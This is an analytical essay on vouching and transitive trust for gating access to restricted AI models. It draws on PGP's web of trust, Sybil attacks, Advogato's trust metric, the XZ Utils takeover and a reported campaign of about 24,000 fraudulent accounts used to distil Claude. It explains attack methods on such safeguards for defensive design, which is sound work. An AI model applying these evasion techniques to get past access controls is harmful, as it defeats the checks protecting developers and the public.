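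The chain would be sound 95% of the time if the five links always failed together and 75% of the time if no two ever did, so the 77% we get by assuming independence is already close to the worst case. When a chain breaks, the gatekeeper loses its reason for believing that this particular person has no wish to attack anyone. Most people have no such wish, so the 23% failure rate doesn't mean that 23% of the people at the end of such chains are dangerous.

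Current AI programmes have fairly short chains. If a developer approves a company and the company approves a user, the chain has two links. If each link has a 0.95 chance of being sound, the chance that both are sound is about 0.90. An outside accreditation body would add a third link and lower the chance to 0.86. The number of people these programmes admit is probably a bigger concern.

Suppose a programme admits 1,000 parties, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. The chance that all of them are harmless is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one is harmful is about 63%. With 50 members it would be about 5%, and with 5,000 it would be over 99%. The 1 in 1,000 rate is only an illustration, because nobody knows the true rate for AI access. But at any fixed rate, a programme that keeps growing will eventually admit someone harmful,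 and its operator should plan for that.

Harmful members may also arrive in groups, as when a front company fills its seats with its own people. Suppose the 1,000 members come in 100 groups of ten, and each group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being entirely harmful. The chance of admitting any harmful members then falls to about 10%, but any harmful group brings ten attackers who can work together. The expected number of harmful members is one whether they arrive separately or in groups, so a gatekeeper that looks only at the average won't see the difference.

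When members can admit other members, a bad member's position in the chain also matters a great deal. If the root and every member in the next three levels each admit five others, the group has 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 members, and the root chose only five of them.

| Level | Members at this level | Members who are, or stand below, one bad member here |
|---|---|---|
| Root | 1 | 781 |
| First | 5 | 156 |
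| Second | 25 | 31 |
| Third | 125 | 6 |
| Fourth | 625 | 1 |

If one member at the first level is bad, that member and the 155 people below them make up 156 of the 781. Most of those 155 may be honest, but each depends on a vouch that leads back to someone who can't be trusted. A gatekeeper who discovers this must either remove many innocent people or keep members whose approval no longer has a reliable basis.

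A bad member picked at random affects fewer than four people on average, including themselves, because 80% of the members below the root are at the fourth level and have admitted nobody. But an attacker who understands the scheme will try to get in near the top. If each of the five first-level members has a 95% chance of being sound, there is a 23% chance that at least one isn't, in which case at least a fifth of the tree below the root depends on a bad voucher.

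Current AI programmes look more like a wide, shallow version of this tree. If 100 organisations each filled 75 seats, the most that Anthropic allows at its penetration-testing level, there would be 7,500 users, and the developer would have examined only the 100 organisations. A bad administrator could misuse at most 75 seats, far fewer than one at the top of a deep tree could. The cap is crude, but it limits the damage even if nobody identifies the bad administrator.

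Designers of automated systems use similar limits. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *NostrAgent*, propose a scheme in which AI agents vouch for one another and delegate tasks. Each delegation must narrow what the next agent may do, and it carries an expiry date and a maximum chain length. Other designs use formulas that reduce trust at each step. *Trust Transitivity and Conditional Belief Reasoning* says that all the formulas then available for passing on trust were ad hoc and poor at predicting how human trust behaves. The same warning applies to the 0.77 above, which shows how quickly small doubts add up but is calculated from a figure, 0.95, that nobody has measured.

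### Several vouchers for one applicant

A gatekeeper can make up for some of this loss by requiring more than one vouch. PGP does a version of this when it accepts a key that several partly trusted people have signed. Suppose three vouchers each pass a bad applicant 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will pass a bad applicant only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that all three vouchers rely on the same false source, such as a forged work history, and all pass the applicant as a result. In the other 95% of cases, they judge independently as before. The chance that a bad applicant gets through is now 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, which is roughly 50 times as high as before. Almost all of it comes from the shared source. Adding seven more vouchers would lower it only to 5.0%, so the gatekeeper would do better to find out where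 the three got their information.

Requiring unanimous approval also turns away many honest applicants. If three independent vouchers each wrongly reject 10% of them, a rule that all three must approve would reject about 27%. Requiring only two approvals would reject just 2.8%, and would also let through 2.8% of bad applicants. Jøsang and colleagues let the owner of a resource make this kind of choice by setting a threshold that no single authorisation can reach, with higher thresholds for more sensitive resources.

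Their paper also warns about a subtler way of counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a gatekeeper trusts two people, both of whom trust Carol as a voucher, and Carol vouches for an applicant. The two routes to the applicant share Carol's vouch. If every link is sound with probability 0.9 and either route is enough, the gatekeeper's trust in Carol comes to 0.96. Multiplying that by 0.9 for Carol's own vouch gives the correct figure, 0.87. Treating the two routes as independent gives 0.93, which can't be right because it is higher than the reliability of the vouch they share.

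Many published formulas are vulnerable to this kind of error. In *Attack-Resistance of Computational Trust Models*, Twigg and Dimmock examined several well-known ones, including an earlier formula of Jøsang's that combines recommendations as if they were independent. They found that an attacker who controlled a single well-placed member could push the result of several of these formulas to almost any value. Their worst-case analysis assumes that every member is equally easy to compromise, and a real gatekeeper might protect its most important vouchers better. Formulas that limit how much trust can flow through any one member are harder to manipulate. Larsen and Moghaddam also treat parallel routes as independent evidence, but their scheme charges money for identities, which makes it expensive to fake many vouchers.

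An AI developer could make this mistake without using any formula. An applicant might supply a certificate, a letter from an employer and a recommendation from a client. If the employer hired the applicant because of the certificate and the client relied on the employer, the developer may count three pieces of evidence when it has only one.

### When a vouch is still worth having

Gatekeepers can't examine every user themselves, so they should still use vouching. *Trust Transitivity and Conditional Belief Reasoning* suggests that they do better to treat a recommendation as evidence about the applicant than to adopt the voucher's trust as their own. The gatekeeper then asks how much more likely a good applicant is than a bad one to get this particular vouch.

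For example, suppose a careful voucher approves 90% of honest applicants and 10% of harmful ones. An honest applicant is then nine times as likely to get the vouch, so the vouch is good evidence of honesty. Now suppose the answer passes through three intermediaries before it reaches the gatekeeper, and each has a 10% chance of reporting a yes whatever they heard. The gatekeeper will hear a yes for 93% of honest applicants and 34% of harmful ones, so the ratio falls from 9 to about 2.7. The vouch is still evidence of honesty, but much weaker. This is also a practical reason for Jøsang's advice to pass on the original recommendation unaltered.

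This example leaves out that applicants can often choose their vouchers. Suppose 10,000 people apply and ten of them are harmful. Most vouchers are as careful as the one above, but one in ten approves everybody. Honest applicants pick a voucher at random.

| Situation | Honest people admitted | Harmful people admitted | Harmful share of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vouching | 9,990 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
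| Every voucher is careful | 8,991 | 1 | About 1 in 9,000 |
| One in ten is lenient; harmful applicants choose at random | 9,091 | 1.9 on average | About 1 in 4,800 |
| One in ten is lenient; harmful applicants seek them out | 9,091 | 10 | About 1 in 910 |

When every voucher is careful, vouching removes nine of the ten harmful applicants. If some vouchers are lenient but harmful applicants don't know which, it still removes about eight. But if all the harmful applicants find a lenient voucher, they all get in, while careful vouchers still turn away some honest people. The harmful share is then slightly higher among those admitted than among all applicants, so on these assumptions a vouch is very weak evidence that someone is harmful.

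This is an extreme case, since some attackers will choose badly or won't know who is lenient. If only half of them find a lenient voucher and the rest go to careful ones, the harmful share falls to about 1 in 1,650, a modest improvement on no vouching. So the value of a vouch depends heavily on how easily attackers can find a lenient voucher. It also depends on how common attackers were to begin with. Bhuiyan and Josang's *Analysing trust transitivity and the effects of unknown dependence* proposes definitions of passed-on trust that take this base rate into account.

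The gatekeeper can recover much of what it has lost if it records who vouched for whom. In the extreme case, everyone who came through a careful voucher is harmless, and all ten harmful people are among the 1,009 who came through a lenient one. About 1 in 100 people in the lenient voucher's group are then harmful, ten times the rate among applicants. A gatekeeper that could examine only about 1,000 people itself should start with that group.

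To do this, the gatekeeper has to know which vouchers are lenient, which it can't learn from a record of successful vouches alone. It also needs to know how often each voucher refuses. A careful voucher in this example refuses about one applicant in ten, so it has only about a 0.5% chance of approving 50 applicants in a row. A voucher with such a record either is lenient or has unusually good applicants, and the gatekeeper should find out which.

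A gatekeeper can also make vouchers pay for their mistakes. Christianson notes that trust does become transitive if each party underwrites the next, agreeing to cover the losses if the next party misbehaves. Alice then doesn't need an opinion about Carol, because Bob will compensate her if Carol lets her down. This could work well for a stolen deposit or a late delivery, but much less well if an approved user of an AI model shut down a hospital network, since most vouchers couldn't cover the cost and money would not undo the harm to patients.

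## The PGP web of trust: what a signature proved

Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP in 1991. Each user has a public key, which other people use to encrypt messages to them, and a private key, which decrypts those messages. If Alice wants to write to Grace, she can easily find a public key with Grace's name on it, but anyone could have made that key, and she can't use encryption to check who did.

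The handbook for GnuPG, a free program that follows the same standard as PGP, has a chapter called *Key Management* that describes how an eavesdropper can read Alice's messages to Grace. The eavesdropper replaces Alice's copy of Grace's public key with their own. They then read each message Alice sends, encrypt it again with Grace's real key and send it on, so neither Alice nor Grace has reason to suspect anything.

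Alice can prevent this by meeting Grace and checking the key's fingerprint, a short code computed from the key. She then signs Grace's key with her own private key to record that she believes it is Grace's. But she can't meet everyone she wants to write to, so PGP also lets her rely on other people's signatures. These signatures form the web of trust, in which Alice is both root and gatekeeper, because all her chains start from her own key and she decides which keys to accept.

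### GnuPG's rule

GnuPG distinguishes whether a key belongs to the person it names from how carefully that person checks other people's keys before signing them. The software works out the first, but Alice has to judge the second herself by rating her trust in each person as unknown, none, marginal or full. Full trust means she considers the person's signature as good as her own. Her ratings stay private.

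By default, GnuPG accepts a key if Alice has signed it, if one fully trusted person has signed it, or if three marginally trusted people have. The signers' own keys must pass the same test, and the path back to Alice's key can be at most five steps long.

A test script in DragonFly BSD, a free operating system that includes GnuPG, contains a small example. Alice trusts Bobby fully, so GnuPG accepts the keys of Carol, David and Frank, which Bobby has signed. All three have signed Grace's key. When Alice gives Carol and David marginal trust, GnuPG still doesn't accept Grace's key, because it needs signatures from three marginally trusted people and has only two. Once she gives Frank marginal trust too, GnuPG accepts the key. If she then limits paths to two steps, GnuPG no longer accepts it, because it is three steps away.

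Three separate people seem to have vouched for Grace's key, but Alice is relying on Bobby alone for their identities. If one impostor had fooled Bobby with three keys, and Alice had rated all three keys, their signatures would still satisfy the rule. Jägenstedt (2013), in *How to find and verify a trust path?*, asked whether requiring a certain number of signatures meant an attacker had to deceive that many people. Daniel Kahn Gillmor, a developer of PGP software, replied that it didn't, because one person can hold many keys.

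### How far the web reached

This rule helps Alice only if she can find a path to the people she writes to. *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust*, a 2011 study by Ulrich, Holz and colleagues, measured how often such paths existed. They downloaded a full December 2009 copy of the public key servers, which store and distribute keys. They drew a map in which each key was a point and each signature an arrow from the signer's key to the key it vouched for.

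| Keys in December 2009 | Number | Share of all keys |
|---|---|---|
| On the key servers | 2,725,504 | 100% |
| Valid, with at least one valid signature given or received | 325,410 | 12% |
| In the largest group whose members all had paths to each other | 44,952 | 1.6% |
| Within five steps of the best-placed member of that group | 40,100 | 1.5% |

Members of the largest group could also find paths to about 92,000 keys outside it. But most keys on the servers had no path leading to them, so their owners could prove who they were only in other ways, such as meeting in person.

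Many paths within the largest group were too long. A member's average distance from the others was typically between four and seven steps, and the average for the whole group was 6.07, above GnuPG's limit of five. By Ulrich and colleagues' own numbers, three quarters of members could reach 30,500 or fewer of the 45,000 keys within that limit, so at least 32% of the group was beyond their reach. The paper's conclusion that about 40,000 keys were reachable is too generous, because that is the figure for the best-placed key. The true figures were probably worse, since a path is useful only if Alice trusts the people along it, and the researchers couldn't see whom each user trusted.

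Many members also depended on a single path. Most keys in the group had only one or two signatures from other people, so they could never satisfy the three-signature rule, GnuPG's more cautious option. Anyone who wanted to use such a key had to trust one of its signers fully. The study gives no exact count of these members, but it calls the problem an important restriction.

The web was at least hard to break apart. Three organisations had signed keys in bulk, one of which had signed 23,813, but removing all three from the map still left 42,455 keys connected. Losing a few members near the top of a vouching tree would have done far more damage.

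Ulrich and colleagues also argue that forging keys on a large scale is harder than it looks. Suppose an attacker, Mallory, makes a false key in Grace's name and signs it with a thousand invented identities. GnuPG will ignore those signatures unless Alice has rated the invented people as trustworthy, which she is unlikely to do for people she has never heard of. This is a good argument, but it depends on Alice setting each rating by hand. A system that only counted signatures would accept the false key. The argument also doesn't cover Mallory deceiving someone Alice trusts.

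### Martin Krafft's identity card

A key-signing party would have been a good place to deceive trusted people. At these parties, PGP users check each other's identity documents, and they later sign each other's keys. Debian, a volunteer project that makes a free operating system, held them at its conferences because it relies on keys to tell which developer did what.

At Debian's *Debconf6 Keysigning Party* (2006), in Oaxtepec, Mexico, a developer named Martin Krafft presented an identity card from the Transnational Republic, which is not a real country. The card had Krafft's real name on it. Krafft (2006) wrote that the people numbered 1 to 102 and 123 to 140 on the list saw the card if they were present, which makes at most 120 people. Only about 10% noticed that the card was unofficial and asked about it. Two earlier trials had gone similarly. Krafft hadn't planned this trial and only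 remembered the idea halfway through the event.

Another developer, Manoj Srivastava, publicly asked people to revoke their signatures on Krafft's key and called the test a "social engineering crack" (*Please revoke your signatures from Martin Kraff's keys*, 2006). Gunnar Wolf, who had been at the party, thought the test had exposed a weakness in the procedure. Srivastava replied that people who break into computers always say that.

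Steve Langasek at first asked why nobody was angry with the nine out of ten who had accepted the card. Within days, Langasek (2006) admitted being one of them and planned to revoke almost every signature from the event. Langasek argued that forging an official document is a crime almost everywhere, but no law stops anyone from printing a private card, so a signer who accepts one makes it far too easy for an attacker to get into the web of trust.

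The 10% figure is rough. One participant had silently marked some keys not to sign, and others may have done the same, so fewer than nine in ten may have signed. Krafft accepted this but replied that many people never get round to signing keys after a party anyway, so a count of signatures would overstate the refusals. The test is good evidence that people weren't examining documents properly, but because many of those present already knew Krafft, it is weaker evidence that a stranger with a false name would have succeeded.

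Wolf later explained in *What defines an identity?* why the checks were so poor. At the previous year's party, about 200 people had stood in a ring and spent two hours passing passports back and forth. By the end, nobody was checking anything, and everyone relied on someone else to report a problem. Signatures from such an event are far from independent, because the same tiredness affects all the signers.

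The people who noticed the card couldn't use the web of trust to warn the others. They asked Krafft for a better document or quietly declined to sign, but neither response was recorded on the key, which showed only who had signed it. Debian eventually changed the format of its keysigning parties to give people more time to talk.

The dispute also showed that Debian's developers disagreed about what they were vouching for. Krafft thought a signature should mean the signer knew the person, and that Debian mainly needed to know it was still dealing with the same person it had admitted. Others wanted a legal name. In a later exchange, one of them argued that a malicious package could do billions of dollars of damage, so Debian needed a physical person it could send to jail. Krafft (2009) asked how Debian would sue someone in Switzerland, Russia, Korea or Senegal.

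### The flood of 2019

In the last week of June 2019, unknown attackers flooded the keys of Gillmor and Robert J. Hansen, another well-known contributor to PGP software, with junk signatures. Hansen (2019) reported almost 150,000 signatures on one key. Gillmor, in *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding*, reported about 55,000 on the other, totaling 17 megabytes. Before the attack, according to Neal (2019), a developer of rival PGP software, downloading one of these keys took only tens of kilobytes.

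As Ulrich and colleagues' argument would suggest, the junk signatures could not help anyone pass off a false key, since nobody trusted the signers. But handling a flooded key slowed GnuPG so much that it was practically unusable. Checking one piece of signed code against Gillmor's key took 145 seconds of processor time instead of less than one. Hansen was more worried about Linux systems, which use PGP signatures to check that software updates are genuine. An attacker could stop a supplier's customers from installing updates by flooding the supplier's key.

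The key servers couldn't delete the junk. In the early 1990s, their designers feared that repressive governments would force operators to replace people's keys, so they made the servers only add information. The servers regularly compared their records, and any server that had lost something got it back from the others. Nobody was in charge of the whole network, and according to Hansen, nobody in the community felt qualified to overhaul the software. Experts had known for about a decade that this kind of attack was possible.

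Ulrich and colleagues had counted this permanence as a strength, because an attacker could hardly make a key disappear. The attackers of 2019 achieved nearly the same result by adding to the keys. They also interfered with revocation. GnuPG usually couldn't import Gillmor's flooded key from the servers, so if Gillmor had revoked it, other people's software might never have received the revocation.

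Hansen advised high-risk users to leave the key-server network immediately, and *OpenPGP flooding attack mitigations* (2019) recommended looking up keys through the domain in a person's email address instead. A new server, keys.openpgp.org, publishes an email address only after its owner confirms it and leaves out other people's signatures.

Most people who send encrypted messages now use neither method. *A Protocol for Solving Certificate Poisoning for the OpenPGP Keyserver Network* (Wolf and Ortega-Arjona, 2024) explains that apps such as Signal and WhatsApp rely on "trust on first use". The app accepts the first key it receives for a contact and can alert the user if the key later changes. An attacker who is already present at first contact can defeat this, so it gives weaker assurance than a careful signature. But it works for more than a billion people without requiring them to understand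 keys or rate how trustworthy their friends are.

The web of trust survives in a few small communities. When someone on a security mailing list asked in December 2025 whether anything still used it, one reply suggested Debian's developer keyring, and Funk (2025), in *Many vulnerabilities in GnuPG*, added the Linux kernel. Debian's list contained 909 keys when Wolf and Ortega-Arjona analysed it. The kernel project also keeps a list, and under *Kernel developer PGP keyring*, a newcomer's key needs a signature from someone already on it, so that the project can trace every key back to the head maintainer, Linus Torvalds. The kernel's system is a vouching chain with one root and a central list, unlike a web in which every user is their own root.

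### Bad design or too few users?

Some of these failures would have disappeared if more people had used the web of trust properly. The shortage of paths is the clearest example, since a single exchange of signatures is enough to connect an isolated group to the main one. GnuPG's *Building your web of trust* describes getting people to use the program and sign enough keys as social rather than technical problems. People also neglected their keys. Leiding and Dähn (2016), in *Dead Letters to Alice*, tested 2.2 million email addresses from PGP keys and found that about 40% no longer existed. Dead addresses don't make the keys false, but they suggest that many owners had stopped maintaining them.

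The flood was a failure of design, because more users would only have given the attackers more keys to flood. Wolf and Ortega-Arjona propose that a server publish a signature only after the key's owner approves it. The change stopped the attack in a trial with five servers and 500 keys, but they published it five years after the flood, and by then many users had moved to other systems.

Growth would also have made it harder to assess other people's judgement, which is the usual objection to transitive trust. GnuPG allows chains of up to five steps by default, but two developers cited by Wolf and Ortega-Arjona thought the web was meaningful for only two steps, or friends of friends. A bigger web would have contained many more strangers at the third, fourth and fifth steps.

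The two kinds of failure are hard to separate. The Linux kernel project's own guide, in a copy hosted by Ac6, says that "very few people understand how the Web of Trust works". If a system asks every user to rate how careful everyone they know is, its designers are partly to blame when most users don't do it.

### What changes when the prize is an AI model

Even a perfect PGP signature proved only identity. Wolf makes the same point, that signatures do not validate a person's worth. GnuPG's trust ratings went slightly further, but they measured how carefully someone signed keys, not their general honesty. Proof of identity is usually enough for private email, because Alice wants her message to reach Grace even if Grace is a crook. But an AI developer has to find out whether Grace is a crook before giving her access to a restricted model.

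Software projects have already suffered from this gap. In the XZ attack, an attacker posing as a developer, probably working for a state, spent two years earning control of a popular Linux tool and nearly caused a disastrous malware attack. LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF* reports that in response, the head of the Linux Foundation asked for a way for developers to prove that they are real people with real relationships. In *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood*, Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026) presented work on this in October and asked how a project can be confident that a contributor isn't malicious.

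Proof that a contributor is a real person would make an invented developer harder to sustain. But a government could have a real employee with a real passport spend the same two years doing useful work before doing any harm.

Debian puts new developers through a separate admission process rather than relying on signatures to judge their character. Their keys then show that the person acting in the project is the one who passed. An AI developer can use an identity check in the same limited way, to link today's user to an earlier decision about them, although the check fails if someone else borrows the user's login.

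A developer that keeps its own list of approved users avoids several of PGP's other failures. It doesn't need to find a chain of strangers linking it to each applicant. Outsiders can't add entries, and for hosted access, the developer can remove a user and cut off their access immediately. It can also record refusals, so a reviewer can see whether an applicant has already been refused elsewhere in the programme.

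But a central list brings back the danger that the key servers' designers were trying to avoid. They expected governments to pressure whoever controlled the records, and in June 2026 the US government did order Anthropic to withdraw a model from its users. A central list also makes an attacker's job simpler, because he has to fool only one gatekeeper to get a restricted model, whereas Mallory would have had to deceive people whom many different users trusted in order to spread a false PGP key widely.

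The developer's reviewers could also face a long queue of unfamiliar documents from many countries, as Debian's signers did. Software can do some of this work without getting tired, but a forgery that gets past it once may get past it every time. A developer could easily adopt Langasek's rule for human signers, which is never to accept a document you can't recognise. But the rule would mainly hurt honest applicants from countries whose documents the reviewers or their software don't recognise.

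## Fake identities and captured vouchers

In a Sybil attack, one party creates many identities that appear to be independent. If a gatekeeper accepts anyone with three vouches, an attacker who gets three false identities accepted can use them to vouch for as many more as they like, whereas a forged passport provides only one. An attacker can also capture a trusted voucher by stealing their credentials, deceiving them or wearing them down.

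### Why counting vouches fails

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper from Microsoft Research, gave the attack its name. It deals with networks of computers that store files or do calculations for each other. These networks often give the same job to several machines to limit the harm one bad machine can do. That protection fails if the machines are really one machine using several names.

Without a trusted agency to confirm who is who, a member of the network can test each new identity itself or rely on identities it has already accepted to vouch for the new one. One possible test is a puzzle that takes so much computing that a single machine will struggle to solve ten at once. But an attacker whose computer is ten times as powerful as the weakest machine on the network can pass as ten machines. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another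 and pass as any number of machines.

Vouching doesn't fix this. If the network accepts anyone with three vouches, three attackers who work together can vouch for an unlimited number of invented machines. Even one attacker with a weak computer can get 333 identities accepted in a network with 1,000 honest members, by showing a different name to each group of three. Every honest member would have tested a real machine and reported the result truthfully. A person could do the same at 333 small key-signing parties, with a different forged document at each.

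Douceur concluded that a large network can't rule out Sybil attacks unless a central authority certifies that different identities belong to different parties. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* agrees that only this approach could eliminate the attack completely, but notes that Douceur offers no way to make sure that nobody gets two certificates. In practice, someone usually has to check this by hand or in person, and the authority also has to find and cancel stolen identities. An AI developer that keeps its own list of approved users still has to do this work.

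### The best that any vouching rule can do

Four years before Douceur's paper, Levien and Aiken (1998), in *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification*, worked out how well the best possible vouching rule could resist attack. They drew each key as a point on a map. An arrow from one key to another means the first key's owner trusts certificates signed with the second. The last arrow in a chain leads to a claim, such as "this is Grace's key". A trust metric is a rule for deciding from the map whether a particular user should accept the claim.

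In a node attack, the attacker steals someone's private key and can sign anything with it. In an edge attack, the attacker only persuades the key's owner to trust a bad key, which is easier but gains the attacker less because the owner has not signed the false claim directly.

If every key has vouches from d people, no metric can withstand the theft of d well-chosen keys. The attacker picks a widely accepted key, such as Grace's, and steals the keys of the d people who vouched for it. The attacker then blocks their real vouches and issues identical ones for a false key in Grace's name. The map of vouches looks the same as before, except that the false key has replaced the real one, so any metric that would have accepted Grace's key will accept the false one.

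An edge attack takes more work. Grace's own vouchers won't sign the false key, so the attacker has to invent d substitutes. Each substitute needs d people to vouch for it, as each real voucher had, so the attacker must deceive up to d² people, or fewer if some of them vouched for several of the real vouchers. In Levien and Aiken's example, d is 10 and this overlap halves the total, so the attacker must either steal 10 keys or deceive 50 key owners.

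Levien and Aiken also designed a metric that comes close to these limits. It treats trust as a flow from the user's own key along the arrows. Most keys can carry at most 1/d of a unit, and the user accepts a claim only if a full unit reaches it. If d is 10, nine stolen keys can deliver only nine tenths of a unit, so the forgery fails. Keys close to the user have to carry more, because the user may have vouched for only a few people. An attacker who steals those keys can fool that user with fewer than ten, but most other users will be safe. In a network of 10,000 keys, their formula implies that nine stolen keys could fool at most 90 users. A metric based only on the length of the shortest chain can fail after a single theft or deception.

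This protection depends on everyone having many vouchers, but Levien and Aiken noted that about 35% of the keys in PGP's main connected group had only one.

Their analysis also assumes that users want to accept nearly every genuine key, though they acknowledged that a high-security system might prefer to accept only a few. A developer with a dangerous model can be that strict and refuse an applicant who has only two vouchers. But if it required ten vouchers from everyone, it would mostly admit well-connected people.

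### How Advogato rationed trust

The 1998 metric evaluates one claim at a time, so an attacker who has captured enough vouchers can reuse them for any number of false keys. In *Attack resistant trust metrics*, Levien (2002) proposed evaluating all applicants together and making them compete for a limited supply of trust. Levien had already built Advogato, a discussion site for free-software developers that worked this way and opened in November 1999.

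Advogato's members certified each other as Apprentice, Journeyer or Master. The software then decided whom to accept at each rank:

1. It started with a few seed members, whom the site trusted without certification. C2 Wiki's *Advogato Trust Metric* lists four.
2. It gave each member a capacity that fell with their distance from the seed. According to Ruderman (2004), in *A comparison of two trust metrics*, the capacity was 800 at the seed, 200 at the next two levels and 50 at the third, and it continued to fall after that.
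3. Each member needed one unit of trust for themselves and could pass the rest of their capacity to people they had certified. A member with a capacity of 50 could pass on 49 units.
4. The software calculated the maximum flow, which is the largest number of members who could receive a unit within these limits, and accepted those members.

Suppose an attacker creates fake accounts and fools some honest members into certifying them. Each fake account needs a unit of trust, which can reach it only through a fooled member. The number of fake accounts that get in therefore can't exceed the total that the fooled members can pass on:

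accepted fakes ≤ sum of (capacity − 1) over all fooled members

The number of accounts the attacker creates makes no difference to this limit.

For example, suppose the capacities are 12 for the seed, 5 for members one step away, 3 at two steps and 1 at three or more. The seed has certified Ann and Ben. Ann has certified Cal and Dan, Ben has certified Fay, and Cal has certified Gus. Mallory fools one of these people into certifying a fake account, then uses that account to certify 1,000 more.

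| Who certifies Mallory's first account | Capacity | Limit on fake accounts | Fake accounts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seed | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| Ben, one step away | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Cal, two steps away | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Gus, three steps away | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Ben has four units to pass on. If Mallory fools him, Fay takes one unit and Mallory's first account takes another. That account is two steps from the seed, so it can pass on two units, and only two of Mallory's other 1,000 accounts get in. If the site had accepted everyone within three steps of the seed, all 1,001 of Mallory's accounts would have got in. Mallory could get slightly more accounts in by persuading Ben to certify several fake ones directly, but no more than four could get in through Ben.

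After about 18 months, Levien reported that the site had more than 1,000 active members and very little spam or abuse, and called this anecdotal evidence that the metric worked. That description seems fair. Acceptance mainly let members post articles and comments and edit project information, so few people had a reason to attack the site seriously.

The members weren't especially careful, either. Someone registered an account called "rms", the initials of Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement. Ruderman found that 288 members had certified the fake account as a Master, making it the fourth most certified account on the site. At least one of them was fairly sure it was fake but felt that Stallman deserved the recognition.

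### Ruderman's objection

The first of Ruderman's two criticisms of the metric itself is that a member's capacity is a poor measure of how hard they are to fool. Someone four steps from the seed might be able to pass on four times as much trust as someone five steps away, but is unlikely to be four times as careful.

The second is that an attacker can raise people's capacities during the attack. In Ruderman's example, capacities fall with distance from 400 to 100, 25, 8, 2 and 1. The attacker fools one member with a capacity of 400 and 400 distant members with a capacity of 1 each. Ruderman measures the effort of fooling someone by their capacity, so the attack takes 800 units of effort. The attacker seems limited to 399 fake accounts, all through the first member, because the distant members have no spare capacity to pass on.

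But the first member has certified one of the attacker's accounts, and that account can certify the 400 distant members. They are then only two steps from the first member, so their capacities rise to 25 and each can pass on up to 24 units. The limit becomes 400 × 24 + 399 = 9,999. In Ruderman's post *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant*, a reader, Matt Brubeck, suggested that this would work only if the attacker could make honest members certify anyone the attacker chose. Ruderman replied that the attacker's own account could do the certifying, and Brubeck agreed.

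This refutes the idea that an attacker's gains are at most proportional to the resources the attack takes. The formula still holds if you use everyone's capacity after the attack, but the site's operators can't know those capacities in advance.

The attack is smaller than the figure of 9,999 suggests, because that figure is only a ceiling. Every accepted account uses a unit that started at the seed. Even if each of Advogato's four seed members had 800 units, the site could not have accepted more than 3,200 accounts, including the honest ones. In Ruderman's example, the first member can still pass on only 399 units. Any further fake accounts would need units that reached the distant members through their other certifiers, who are also far from the seed and have few units to pass on.

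Ruderman preferred PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages. A page's score is the chance that someone following links at random will stop there, given a fixed probability, p, of stopping at each page they reach. If the person never starts on the attacker's pages, those pages' total score can't exceed (1/p − 1) times the score that the fooled pages had before the attack. If p is 0.2, for example, the limit is four times that score. PageRank avoids the problem of rising capacities, but a gatekeeper would still have to decide what score is high enough for admission.

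Neither method guarantees that every accepted member is honest. Levien acknowledged that the Advogato metric limits how many hostile members get in but can't keep out any particular one. A few spammers among hundreds of members would be a good result for a discussion site, but a few attackers could be a disaster if members had access to a model that can break into hardened networks.

### The takeover of XZ Utils

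Metrics like these are meant to force an attacker to fool several people, or someone close to the seed. The XZ attacker had to win over only one person, Lasse Collin, who maintained the file-compression tool XZ Utils as an unpaid hobby.

According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan sent Collin a small, harmless contribution in October 2021, then sent more. By late April 2022, Collin had accepted four. Around then, an account named Jigar Kumar began to complain that contributions were waiting too long, and later wrote that nothing would improve until the project had a new maintainer. Another account, Dennis Ens, asked why Collin didn't hand over part of the work. Collin explained that long-term mental health problems had limited what was possible, and that Tan might take on a bigger role.

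Many of the complainers' email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. They were probably fakes, created to push Collin into giving Tan more control. If so, the plan worked. By the end of 2022, Tan could change the code directly and, according to The Intercept (2024), no longer needed anyone's approval. In February 2024, Tan published a version with a hidden backdoor, and Debian added it to its development system two days later. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in late March. In mid-April, Fortune (2024) reported that nobody knew who Tan was.

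Collin had better evidence about Tan than most vouchers have about anyone, because the two had worked together for months and the work was good. That evidence showed that Tan was competent, but not what Tan intended. The Linux distributions that used XZ Utils had even less evidence. They trusted the project's releases, so when Collin handed over control, they began to rely on Tan without deciding to.

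The fake accounts pressured Collin, which made it harder for him to keep saying no. They didn't need to vouch for Tan, because Collin already had a good opinion of Tan's work. A trust metric wouldn't detect this pressure, and limiting how much each account's vouch counts would not have reduced it.

Ginn and Arasaratnam (2024) warned in *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering* that XZ Utils might not be an isolated case. The OpenJS Foundation, which hosts widely used JavaScript projects, had received a series of suspicious emails. The Record reported that none of the senders got privileged access, and that the project had security policies in place. The foundation also found suspicious patterns at two other projects. One failed attempt doesn't prove that the policies stopped it, but an exhausted maintainer can refuse a persistent stranger more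 easily by pointing to a rule than by relying on their own judgement.

An administrator at an approved company could easily end up in Collin's position. If several colleagues say a project will miss its deadline unless a helpful new contractor gets access to a restricted model, the administrator will feel pressure to agree, even if no one has checked the contractor. Letting the administrator refer the request to someone outside the project would help.

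### Fraudulent accounts at Anthropic

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities by distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Developers often distil their own models legitimately, but Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China and said these companies had broken its terms.

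The companies used services that resell access to AI models through large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 of them at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it.

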